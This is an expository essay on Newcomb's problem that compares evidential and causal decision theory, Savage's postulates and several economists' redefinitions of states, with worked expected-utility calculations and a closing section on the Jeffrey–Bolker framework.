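# Formalising Newcomb's problem: what a revised foundation for decision theory would have to change

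## Newcomb's problem and the standard assumptions of decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. The standard theory starts from how probable she thinks various facts are and how much she values the possible results. Its main rule is to choose the option whose results are best on average, weighted by probability. A second rule, which seems even safer, is to choose one option over another if it does better however the facts turn out. In the thought experiment known as Newcomb's problem, these two rules lead to different choices. Resolving the conflict requires examining the theory's mathematical assumptions about what a state of the world is, whether an agent's own acts have probabilities, and what stays the same when she compares acts.

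### The two boxes

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice. If he expected one-boxing, he put the million in the opaque box, and if he expected two-boxing, he left it empty. He has nearly always been right about such choices, and nothing the agent does now can change what he did. She knows all of this.

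Let M stand for the $1,000,000 that may be in the opaque box, T for the $1,000 in the transparent one, and R for the probability that the prediction is right given either choice. The problem has four possible results.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing (box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | M + T = $1,001,000 | T = $1,000 |

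William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the puzzle around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". It reached a wide public in July 1973 through Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. Readers sent so many letters that Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, gave Nozick the column the next year to reply. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box and 37 favoured taking both. Thirteen called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four argued that no such predictor could exist, and five proposed some way of cheating. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

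The argument for one-boxing is that the predictor has almost certainly foreseen the agent's choice, so she will almost certainly find the million if she one-boxes and almost certainly leave with $1,000 if she two-boxes. The argument for two-boxing is that she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whether or not the million is there. If it is, she gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sharpens this second argument with an imagined friend who has seen inside the opaque box and promised to signal which choice would pay more. Whatever the friend saw, the signal will be to take both boxes, so the agent knows the advice in advance and could follow it even without the friend.

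Many of Gardner's correspondents thought the two-boxer was trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that this was too simple, because the two-boxer fully expects to get $1,000 and still thinks two-boxing is right.

### Expected utility, evidential and causal

A probability, in this literature, is usually a degree of confidence. It runs from 0, for a claim the agent is sure is false, to 1, for a claim she is sure is true. Conditional probability measures her confidence in one claim on the assumption that another is true. The probability of S given A is

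P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A),

and it has a value only if P(A) is above zero. Suppose an agent has not made up her mind about the boxes. She gives one-boxing a probability of 0.5, and gives "I one-box and the opaque box is full" a probability of 0.495. Her probability for a full box given that she one-boxes is then 0.495 / 0.5, or 0.99.

A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values a result. In Newcomb's problem, counting each dollar as one unit of utility does little harm. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by the probabilities of those results. For example, a ticket with a one-in-four chance of $100 has an expected utility of 25.

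The probabilities used to weight an option's outcomes can depend on the option itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who decides not to study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and also if he is going to fail. His argument fails because studying makes passing more likely. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns numbers to a similar case. Passing is worth 1 with studying and 5 without, and failing is worth −8 with studying and −2 without. If the student has a 90% chance of passing with study and a 20% chance without, the expected utility of studying is 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. Studying is therefore the better choice, even though not studying has the higher utility whether the student passes or fails.

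Each state S is therefore weighted by the probability of S if the agent does A, and decision theorists interpret that "if" in two ways. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the conditional probability of S given A. In the formulas below, U is utility and Σ is the sum over all states.

EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the difference the act would make through its effects.

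CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S would hold if A were done) × U(A and S)

Robert Stalnaker suggested the causal weighting to David Lewis in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print. Lewis later got the same effect by including the causal facts in the states.

For the student the two formulas agree, since studying raises the chance of passing by helping to cause it. For the boxes they don't. Take R = 0.99. Under EDT,

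one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Under CDT the agent has to ask how probable it is that the box would be full if she one-boxed, and how probable if she two-boxed. Her act has no effect on the contents, so both questions have the same answer. Call it q. Then

one-boxing: q × M + (1 − q) × 0 = qM

two-boxing: q × (M + T) + (1 − q) × T = qM + T.

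Two-boxing comes out ahead by T ($1,000) for every value of q. The comparison does not involve R, so a better predictor would not change the result.

Under EDT everything turns on R, and it is easy to find where the verdict flips. One-boxing has expected utility RM. Two-boxing has (1 − R)(M + T) + RT, which simplifies to (1 − R)M + T. One-boxing is better when

RM > (1 − R)M + T, that is, when R > (M + T) / 2M = 0.5005.

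| R | EDT: one-boxing | EDT: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Newcomb's problem arises even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the accuracy the predictor must exceed as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If the agent values every dollar equally, r is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005. If each further dollar is worth less to her, r is higher and the threshold rises, but slowly. Even if the thousand were worth a tenth of the million to her, the threshold would be only 0.55.

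Lewis used the low threshold to answer the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too outlandish to matter. In his version of the Prisoners' Dilemma, two people are kept apart and each may take $1,000. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines the thousand. If the two are even slightly alike in how they decide, each one's choice predicts the other's poorly, but well enough for both to face Newcomb's problem. On Lewis's account, the prediction need not come before the choice, and the problem requires only that the agent's choice have no effect on the process that determines whether she gets the million. Lewis would take the thousand however reliable that process was.

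R is the probability of a correct prediction given the choice, which may not be what a predictor's published record measures. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, report the philosopher Isaac Levi's warning that "right 90 percent of the time" most naturally describes the probability of the choice given the prediction. These two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose that out of 1,000 players, a predictor expects 10 to one-box, and 9 of them do, while he expects 990 to two-box, and 891 of them do. Then 90% of his predictions of each kind are correct. But the other 99 players he expected to two-box also one-boxed, so only 9 of the 108 one-boxers, about 8%, found a full box.

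### Savage's framework

The standard foundation for expected utility is older than either EDT or CDT. It comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) to derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences alone. Gaifman and Liu's *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* credits Savage's system, rather than Frank Ramsey's earlier one, with making the approach well known.

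In Savage's framework, the world is whatever the agent is uncertain about. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an event is a set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent. An act is a function that assigns to each state the consequence the agent would get. Savage's example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten.

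| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

Savage defines an act by its consequences in each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act.

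Seven postulates, P1 to P7, constrain the agent's preferences among acts. P1 makes these preferences an ordering, which means that she can compare any two acts and that her preferences are transitive. P2 is based on what Savage called the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew the Democrat was, so he buys without waiting for the result. Savage thought that no other principle beyond logic was so readily accepted, except possibly the ordering of preferences.

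The postulate differs slightly from the story of the businessman. Under P2, an agent's preference between two acts does not depend on the states in which both acts have the same consequences. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain it with a horse race. A bettor prefers a ticket that pays $100 if horse A wins to one that pays $100 if horse B wins. If both tickets are changed so that they also pay $100 if horse C wins, P2 requires her to still prefer the ticket with horse A on it. They point out that the businessman compares only two acts and that his reasoning is an instance of dominance.

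Under P3, learning that an event has happened never reverses the agent's preference between two consequences. From the first three postulates, Savage derived a dominance theorem for cases where the states are divided into finitely many events and each act has a single consequence within each event. The agent prefers one act to another if its consequence is at least as good in every event and better in some event that she does not regard as virtually impossible. If the events are "box full" and "box empty", an agent who likes money and satisfies these three seemingly innocuous postulates has to take both boxes.

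The remaining postulates introduce numbers. If someone can win a prize by betting correctly on whether the brown egg or the white egg is good, her choice shows which event she finds more probable. P4 requires that this choice not depend on the size of the prize. P5 excludes an agent who cares about nothing. P6 lets an agent divide the states into events so improbable that none could alone overturn a strict preference, and P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences.

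Savage then proved a representation theorem, a proof that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. There is exactly one probability measure P over events, and a utility function U that is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit, such that she prefers act f to act g exactly when

Σ P(s) × U(f(s)) > Σ P(s) × U(g(s)).

(With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum.) This is a strong result because the agent need not have started with any numbers, but it is not evidence that she calculates with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* allow that some other formula might represent the same preferences and match her psychology better. Savage wanted the postulates mainly as a check on his own consistency, much as one uses logic. A person who finds that her preferences violate the postulates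 has reason to reconsider those preferences.

Savage's formula weights outcomes by the unconditional probability of each state, P(s). EDT instead uses a probability conditional on the act, and CDT uses the probability of what would hold if the agent performed the act. In Savage's table, the agent therefore uses the same probability for a given column in every row.

### The choice of states

The postulates constrain preferences once the states are chosen, but they include no method for choosing them. Schmidtz and Wright present two tables for Newcomb's problem. One has the columns "box full" and "box empty", as above, and the other sorts the same four results by whether the predictor was right.

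| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | M | $0 |
| Two-box | T | M + T |

Two-boxing dominates in the full/empty table, but neither act dominates here, because one-boxing is ahead by $999,000 if the prediction is right and behind by $1,001,000 if it is wrong. The agent now has to weigh the columns by their probabilities. If the prediction is right with probability R = 0.99, Savage's formula gives one-boxing $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, which are exactly EDT's figures. If we change only the states, from right/wrong to full/empty, the same formula puts two-boxing ahead by $1,000 for any probability q of "full", which is CDT's answer.

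Merging the two tables into a finer one does not help. Savage held that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle, and combining the headings gives four states: full and right, full and wrong, empty and right, and empty and wrong. But each of these states settles what the agent does. If the box is full and the prediction is right, for example, she has one-boxed. An act has no consequence in a state where she does something else, so no act can be a function on all four states.

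Savage called the simplified descriptions that people use in practice "small worlds". He admitted he was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds" and left the selection to judgment and experience. Judgment is enough in the eggs case, but Newcomb's problem needs a stricter criterion, usually that the states be independent of the acts. The student's table failed this requirement because passing depended on studying.

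Independence, however, can be probabilistic or causal, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the whole disagreement between EDT and CDT to this ambiguity. The right/wrong table satisfies probabilistic independence, because the prediction is equally likely to be right whichever choice the agent makes. The full/empty table does not, because the probability that the box is full is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. For causal independence, the results swap. The act has no influence on what is in the box, but it does influence whether the prediction is right. If the million is already in place, the agent makes the prediction right by taking one box and wrong by taking two.

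Nozick had considered the probabilistic requirement in 1969 and rejected it, for a reason he repeated in Gardner's column. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S died young of a hereditary disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards scholarship. T had neither the gene nor the tendency. The man would slightly prefer being an academic to being a baseball player, but he reasons that choosing scholarship would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice is evidence about who his father is but has no effect on it. If Nozick is right, probabilistic dependence alone cannot disqualify a dominance argument.

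The disease case is a strong argument against anyone who would one-box simply because the probabilities depend on the act. Nozick pointed out that it is not conclusive, because whatever makes one case clear and another hard may also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who argues from the disease case to Newcomb's problem must therefore explain why Newcomb's problem is so much harder, and the explanation must not itself be a reason to decide the two differently. Nozick required the same of one-boxers who compare Newcomb's problem to a game in which the agent moves first and openly.

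### What the framework takes for granted

A reliable predictor calls into question six assumptions that are relevant here, including the independence of acts and states. For each one, someone has proposed giving it up.

1. Act-state independence. In Savage's formula a state has one probability, whichever act the agent has in mind. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* makes the causal version an explicit condition on a well-formed decision problem: the agent must not believe that she can causally influence which state obtains.

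2. Preferences over every function from states to consequences. The full/empty table has two states and four possible consequences, which makes sixteen functions. The agent can choose only two of them. Another of the sixteen pays $1,001,000 whether the box is full or empty, and Savage's agent must have a preference about that one too. His proof leans heavily on such constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu object that many of them are impossible even to conceive, like arriving by plane on a day when the airline has cancelled the flight. They also show that for acts with finitely many consequences, two constant acts that the agent does not rank equally are enough, so this assumption can shrink a good deal without disturbing the rest.

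3. No probabilities for acts. P covers events, events are sets of states, and acts are functions. "I one-box" therefore has no probability in Savage's framework, and neither does "the box is full, given that I one-box", since the definition divides by the probability of one-boxing. Nobody can so much as write down EDT's formula without first putting acts among the things that have probabilities, as Richard Jeffrey did in the 1960s.

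4. A single act as the thing evaluated. Savage allowed an act to be very large. A plan with provisions for later contingencies counts as one decision, on the principle of "Look before you leap". Taken to the limit, the principle would have the agent settle on one policy for the rest of her life, down to the last detail, which he thought ridiculous as a practical demand. But large or small, an act is still a row of consequences. Two ways of reaching a decision that end in the same act have the same value, and the framework has no place for a separate question about which way of deciding is better.

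5. An environment that does not respond to how the agent decides. In Savage's scheme the consequence depends on the state and the act and on nothing else about the agent. Nozick's original story already strains this, because his predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if he expects the agent to choose at random. Someone who tosses a coin and ends up taking only the opaque box has done just what a deliberate one-boxer does, and will probably find nothing in it.

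6. An agent who knows all logical truths. Savage listed the decimal expansion of π among the things a person might be uncertain about, then called the example anomalous, since enough thinking would settle any digit of it. In a footnote he drew the consequence that a perfectly logical person cannot be uncertain about any decidable mathematical proposition. Gaifman and Liu grant that such unlimited powers of deduction are unrealistic, and keep them. For most decisions the idealisation is harmless. But Lewis thought that the best way to predict a choice was to simulate it, with a replica of the agent that could be a pattern of bits in a computer. If the agent's deliberation is itself a computation and the predictor has run the same one, then what she will choose is a mathematical fact like a digit of π, and an agent who knew all such facts would know her choice before she had begun to deliberate.

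## Keeping the standard framework and redefining its states

The least drastic response to Newcomb's problem keeps all of Savage's mathematics and attributes the difficulty to how the decision table defines its states. Savage wanted a state to include everything relevant. "Box full" and "box empty" arguably don't, because neither specifies whether the contents would have been the same if the agent had chosen differently. Several economists define states that always specify this.

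### States as functions from acts to consequences

Savage starts with states and defines an act as a function from states to consequences. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, defends the reverse order, which he finds in Peter Fishburn's 1970 work and in later papers. The theorist first lists the agent's possible acts and their possible consequences. A state is then a function that assigns one consequence to each act, and the state space is the set of all such functions.

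Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, illustrate this with three acts that have two possible consequences each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The agent may delete any state that she judges certain not to occur. Karni shows how much can depend on these judgments by rebuilding Savage's omelette example. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl can turn out well or badly, and so can breaking it into the saucer. Throwing it away always leaves a five-egg omelette, and nobody finds out whether the egg was good. This makes four states. In two of them, which are Savage's two columns, the egg would seem equally good or equally rotten in the bowl and the saucer. In the other two, it would seem good in one and rotten in the other. Savage omitted these because he assumed that inspection is infallible. Karni objects that this is for the cook to decide, since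 she can give those two states a probability of zero herself if she trusts both inspections.

The construction also handles acts that influence events. Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, considers a homeowner who may install a lightning rod. "The house burns down" cannot be a state, because the rod makes a fire less likely. Machina's states are a big lightning strike, which burns the house down with or without a rod; a small strike, which burns it down only without one; and no strike. The rod does not affect the lightning, and each state settles what would happen under either act. The same approach works for the student deciding whether to study. Suppose he gives probability 0.2 to passing whatever he does, 0.1 to failing whatever he does, and 0.7 to passing only if he studies. Savage's formula then gives the correct values, 0.1 for studying and −0.6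 for not studying, with a single probability for each state.

### Four states for Newcomb's problem

One-boxing yields M or nothing, and two-boxing yields M + T or T, so there are four functions from acts to consequences. Each pair below gives the result of one-boxing and then the result of two-boxing.

| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| (M, M+T) | The box is full whichever choice she makes |
| (0, T) | The box is empty whichever choice she makes |
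| (M, T) | The box is full if she one-boxes and empty if she two-boxes |
| (0, M+T) | The box is empty if she one-boxes and full if she two-boxes |

Unlike "full and right", none of these states settles what the agent does, so both acts are functions on all four.

Gilboa (2009), in *The Definition of States*, also treats Newcomb's problem as a lesson in how to define states, and classifies it under causality. He finds it hard to see how he could know that an omniscient predictor exists and still keep a notion of free will, so he changes the story. The four states do not require omniscience, because the agent can assign probabilities to them no matter how reliable she thinks the predictor is.

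Two-boxing no longer dominates, because it is better in (M, M+T), (0, T) and (0, M+T) but worse by $999,000 in (M, T). Savage's dominance theorem is still true but does not apply here. If the agent deletes no states, one act can dominate another only if its worst consequence is at least as good as the other's best. Any other dominance argument requires the agent to judge first that some states are impossible.

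The agent must therefore calculate. Two-boxing yields T in every state, and it also yields M in (M, M+T) and (0, M+T). One-boxing yields M in (M, M+T) and (M, T), and nothing otherwise. So

EU(one-boxing) = M × [P(M, M+T) + P(M, T)]

EU(two-boxing) = M × [P(M, M+T) + P(0, M+T)] + T.

P(M, M+T) appears in both lines and cancels. One-boxing has the higher expected utility exactly when

P(M, T) − P(0, M+T) > T/M = 0.001.

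| P(M, M+T) | P(0, T) | P(M, T) | P(0, M+T) | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0 | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The top row is the full/empty table with even odds, and the bottom row is the right/wrong table with R = 0.99. Each of those tables contains only two of the four states and implicitly assigns the other two a probability of zero. Using all four states removes the need to choose between the tables. The one-boxer and the two-boxer can use the same states, formula and utilities, and disagree only about probabilities.

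The left side of the inequality equals the probability that one-boxing would yield M minus the probability that two-boxing would yield M + T. If the agent sets these probabilities at R and 1 − R, the difference is 2R − 1, which exceeds 0.001 when R exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as under EDT.

The middle row shows how little doubt it takes to change the choice. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in 500 that a hidden trapdoor empties the box when she reaches for both, and no chance of a device that does the reverse. She should one-box, and even a committed causal decision theorist would agree, because reaching for both might cause the box to be emptied. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, found the same sensitivity in a puzzle of Daniel Ellsberg's. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown mix.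 Many people would rather bet on red than on green, yet would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". With three states, one for each colour, these preferences violate Savage's P2. Schipper adds a state in which the bets on red and on "green or blue" pay and the other two do not, as if the urn might also hold a brown ball. If the urn holds 30 balls of each ordinary colour and the brown one, a $100 bet is worth about $34 on red, $33 on green, $67 on "green or blue" and $66 on "red or blue", so the preferences maximise expected utility. A theorist who calls a choice irrational is therefore relying on a list of states that the chooser may not share.

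### Counterfactuals and dependency hypotheses

Causal decision theorists use much the same states. Schipper notes that Gibbard and Harper discussed the construction in the 1970s and attributed it to Jeffrey. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. They call a proposition of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen" a counterfactual. Each of the four states is a pair of counterfactuals, one for each act. The probability that one-boxing would yield M is the sum of the probabilities of (M, M+T) and (M, T), so Savage's formula applied to these states gives the same result as Gibbard and Harper's.

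They two-box because of how they define causal independence. As the philosopher Kevin Dorst sets out the definition, a state S is causally independent of the choice between acts A and B if and only if S would hold if A were done exactly when it would hold if B were done. Let S be "the box is full". The condition holds in (M, M+T) and (0, T) but fails in (M, T) and (0, M+T). An agent certain that her choice doesn't affect the contents must therefore give both (M, T) and (0, M+T) a probability of zero. The difference between those probabilities is then zero, which is below 0.001, so she two-boxes however accurate the predictor is.

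One-boxers can dispute the counterfactuals. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that a man who has not yet made up his mind has very good reason to say that if he were to two-box, he would get only the thousand, since he thinks this highly probable given that he two-boxes. He has no reason to say that he would get the million as well. This reasoning puts nearly all his probability on (M, T). But the paper concedes in the same passage that if he one-boxes, he will leave behind a thousand that he would get if he were to two-box, as in (M, M+T). The one-boxer's reading in effect sets the probability of a counterfactual equal to a conditional probability. This is awkward in Nozick's disease case, where the man would have to say that if he became a scholar, S would be his father.

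Chance raises a further difficulty, because each of the four states fixes exactly what each act would yield, but there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both "if I tossed it, it would land heads" and its counterpart for tails may then be false or indeterminate, and their probabilities need not sum to one. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* sorts causal theories by how determinate they take an act's outcome to be. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper assume that there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have. Lewis and Brian Skyrms assume only a fact about the chance of each outcome, while Howard Sobel and James Joyce allow even the chances to be indeterminate.

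Skyrms separates the factors that the agent cannot influence from those that she may. Let K be a full specification of the factors outside her influence and C a specification of the factors she may influence. The value of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K and A) × U(C and K and A),

where the first sum runs over every K and the second over every C. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and tossing it pays $100 on heads. The kind of coin is K and the way it lands is C, so tossing is worth 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $100 = $75. The calculation uses no fact about how an untossed fair coin would have landed.

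Lewis's formula is shorter. A dependency hypothesis specifies, as fully as possible, how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. If K stands for such a hypothesis, then

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A).

This is Savage's formula with dependency hypotheses as the states and a utility that may also depend on the act. For Lewis, (M, T) is the hypothesis that taking the second box would cause the opaque one to be empty, which is coherent but which the agent knows to be false. In Skyrms's version, the contents of the box are among the factors she cannot influence, so every K specifies "full" or "empty", and (M, T) never arises. In both versions, the chance of a full box is the same for either act under every K to which the agent gives any probability. If she thought her act could affect that chance, the same threshold would apply, and one-boxing would have the higher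 expected utility when it raised the chance of a full box by more than 0.001, averaged over the possible K.

### States that nobody can observe

Karni's states are lists of counterfactuals. Only one act is ever performed, and its consequence rules out some states but doesn't identify the true one. In Karni's example, a patient who has an operation at Johns Hopkins will never learn how the same operation would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. Similarly, an agent who one-boxes and finds the million knows that either (M, M+T) or (M, T) holds, but nothing she does later can reveal which. The whole disagreement about Newcomb's problem depends on the probability of (M, T).

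This is a particular problem for Karni, who wants events to be verifiable so that people can settle bets on them. A bet on (M, T) could never be settled. A bet on the million that is void unless the agent one-boxes could be settled, but it would not distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers. If they accept R = 0.99, both would price it at 99 cents on the dollar, because it measures the conditional probability, on which they agree.

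Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, see this as a reason to trust the axioms less. In another of Ellsberg's experiments, one urn has 50 black and 50 red balls and a second has 100 in an unknown mix. People who prefer betting on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on, violate P2, but to prove this a theorist has to construct states that specify a draw from each urn. The proof depends on the event that one ball is black and the other red, and the player never learns whether it occurred because she draws from only one urn. Gilboa and colleagues find the axioms persuasive when a small state space comes with the problem, but much less so when a theorist has constructed the states, in which case they think violating the axioms may be more rational. They think the difficulty is worse when the agent suspects that her choices affect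 the outcome. For example, someone who starts a business in one industry never learns how she would have done in another.

Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020), in *States and Contingencies*, turn this into a general dilemma. States that resolve all uncertainty give the theory much of its power, but they can make the preferences it rests on unobservable. They introduce contingencies, which may leave some uncertainty unresolved, so that preferences over functions from contingencies to outcomes are observable at least in principle. An earlier version, *States and Eventualities*, argued that a state is tacitly assumed to be independent of the process by which anyone observes the preferences. States and contingencies coincide in simple problems but seem to differ in Newcomb's problem. "Full" and "empty" look like contingencies, since anyone can open the box, but they do not settle what would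 have happened under the other choice.

There are two replies. Machina argues that identifying the true state afterwards doesn't help predict a choice, because people choose beforehand. An observer needs to know the set of states the agent has in mind. Savage, in a passage that Karni quotes, thought it legitimate to ask a person what he would do in a hypothetical situation, especially to check the consistency of his own decisions. Both replies are fair, and behaviour is more informative than the objection suggests. Suppose T rises while M and the predictor stay the same. If an agent who values every dollar equally keeps one-boxing until T reaches $980,000, her choices show that her P(M, T) exceeds her P(0, M+T) by 0.98, but not why. She may believe in a trapdoor, or she may be treating the conditional probability as the probability of the counterfactual. A causalist would say that only the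 trapdoor justifies her choice.

### Incoherent acts

The full/empty table already required preferences over sixteen functions. With four states and four consequences, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 functions, and the agent can still choose only two of them.

Many of the new functions assign outcomes that the states rule out. In Schipper's example, an agent chooses whether to own a firm, and each act yields either $100 or nothing, which gives four states and sixteen functions. One of the functions pays $100 in every state, including the state in which both acts yield nothing. Schipper calls a function coherent if, in every state, it gives the agent an outcome that one of her acts would yield there. Only four of the sixteen functions are coherent, and none of those is constant. In Newcomb's problem, sixteen of the 256 functions are coherent, and again none is constant. Restricting the framework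 to coherent functions would therefore fail to meet even Gaifman and Liu's weaker version of Savage's requirement, which calls for only two constant acts.

Schipper considers three solutions and finds that each limits what choices can reveal about beliefs. The theorist could keep only the states in which every consequence is available through some act. Newcomb's problem has four consequences and two acts, so no state would remain. She could keep all the states and discard the incoherent functions, but that would leave far fewer preferences from which to derive probabilities. Or she could accept the incoherent functions and treat them like badly drafted contracts, which people sign and later dispute in court.

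Karni answers this by combining acts with bets. A homeowner facing a hurricane can board up the windows and also buy insurance, which adds payments that boarding up could not. Newcomb's prizes are sums of money, so a third party could in principle pay the agent $1,001,000 if the state were (0, T). This makes the function conceivable, but the third party would have to know that the state was (0, T) rather than (0, M+T), and no one could tell which it was if the agent had one-boxed and found nothing.

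### Letting probabilities depend on the act

Other economists keep the observable states and let their probabilities vary. Jacques Drèze developed a theory of this kind for cases such as insurance, where a policyholder can make a fire less likely, and Karni published another in 2011. Each act A has its own probability measure over the states, written P_A, and

EU(A) = Σ P_A(S) × U(A and S).

The columns can then stay "full" and "empty". If the probability of a full box is x for one-boxing and y for two-boxing, their expected values are xM and yM + T, so one-boxing has the higher expected value when x − y > 0.001. This is the same condition as before, because x − y equals P(M, T) − P(0, M+T), but the agent needs only two probabilities instead of a distribution over states that no one can observe.

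These theories give up Savage's single probability measure and therefore need different axioms. The notation also leaves open what P_A means. An evidentialist can set x = R and y = 1 − R, a causalist can set x = y, and the formula allows both. The ambiguity is easy to miss in insurance examples, because installing sprinklers both prevents fires and is evidence that there will be none. Peter Fishburn, in a survey of such theories, notes that one may assign probabilities to statements of the form "if I do such-and-so", and cites his own work of 1964 alongside Gibbard and Harper's. An economist and a causal decision theorist can write the same expression, but in Newcomb's problem they still have to decide what its "if" means.

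### Utility over what would have happened

If a state includes what every act would have yielded, an agent's utility can depend on what the other acts would have yielded, though ordinary utility depends only on what she receives. In the calculation above, the one-boxer's million has the same value in (M, M+T), where two-boxing would have yielded $1,000 more, as in (M, T), where it would have yielded only $1,000.

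*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives axioms for an agent who cares about what would have happened under a different choice as well as what did happen. One example is a doctor who tries above all to do no harm. She thinks it is worse for a patient to die from an experimental drug when the standard treatment would have saved them than to die on the standard treatment when the drug would have saved them. Her utility is a function of the treatment she gives and of both potential outcomes, meaning what would happen under each treatment.

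Critics had argued that counterfactual utilities violate John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for preferences among gambles. Koch and colleagues reply that violations can occur if the preferences are about realised outcomes alone. But if each gamble is a probability distribution over the act and all potential outcomes, preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when some counterfactual utility represents them, and that utility is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Adding a further axiom restores ordinary utility. It requires indifference between two gambles if the agent performs the same act in both and the outcome of that act has the same probabilities, whatever the other acts would have led to.

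In Newcomb's problem, the change leaves the threshold at 0.001 if the agent dislikes missing out on money in proportion to the amount she misses, because her regret then widens the gap between the two acts by the same factor in each state. If her regret grows faster than the amount, and P(0, M+T) is zero, the threshold falls, because missing $999,000 in (M, T) counts for more than 999 times as much as missing $1,000.

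But an agent with a utility of this second kind also needs the joint probability of the two results, P(M, T). If the probability that each act would lead to its predicted result is R = 0.99, P(M, T) can be anywhere from 0.98 to 0.99. An agent with ordinary utility can ignore this range, because her expected utilities depend only on the separate probabilities for each act. Koch and colleagues explain that the expected value of a counterfactual utility usually depends on the joint distribution of the potential outcomes, which no data show because each patient receives only one treatment. The exceptions are utilities that add up a separate term for each potential outcome, but with only two acts, these always rank the acts as some ordinary utility would.

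## Putting acts and states in one probability space: the Jeffrey–Bolker framework

The economists who redefined Savage's states still kept acts, states and consequences separate. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated all three as propositions, which are claims that may be true or false, and gave every proposition both a probability and a utility. "I one-box" therefore has a probability, just as "the box is full" does, and the agent can ask how probable the second is given the first. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms.

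### The case against the division

In Savage's framework, the utility of a consequence doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, doubts that ordinary consequences are like this. One of Savage's examples is a refreshing swim with friends. But the value of the swim depends on how likely the swimmer thinks she is to get cramp, and the value of swimming with cramp depends on how likely she thinks she is to drown. Broome allows that complete possible worlds might serve as consequences, since they leave nothing open, but anything less specific is a kind of gamble.

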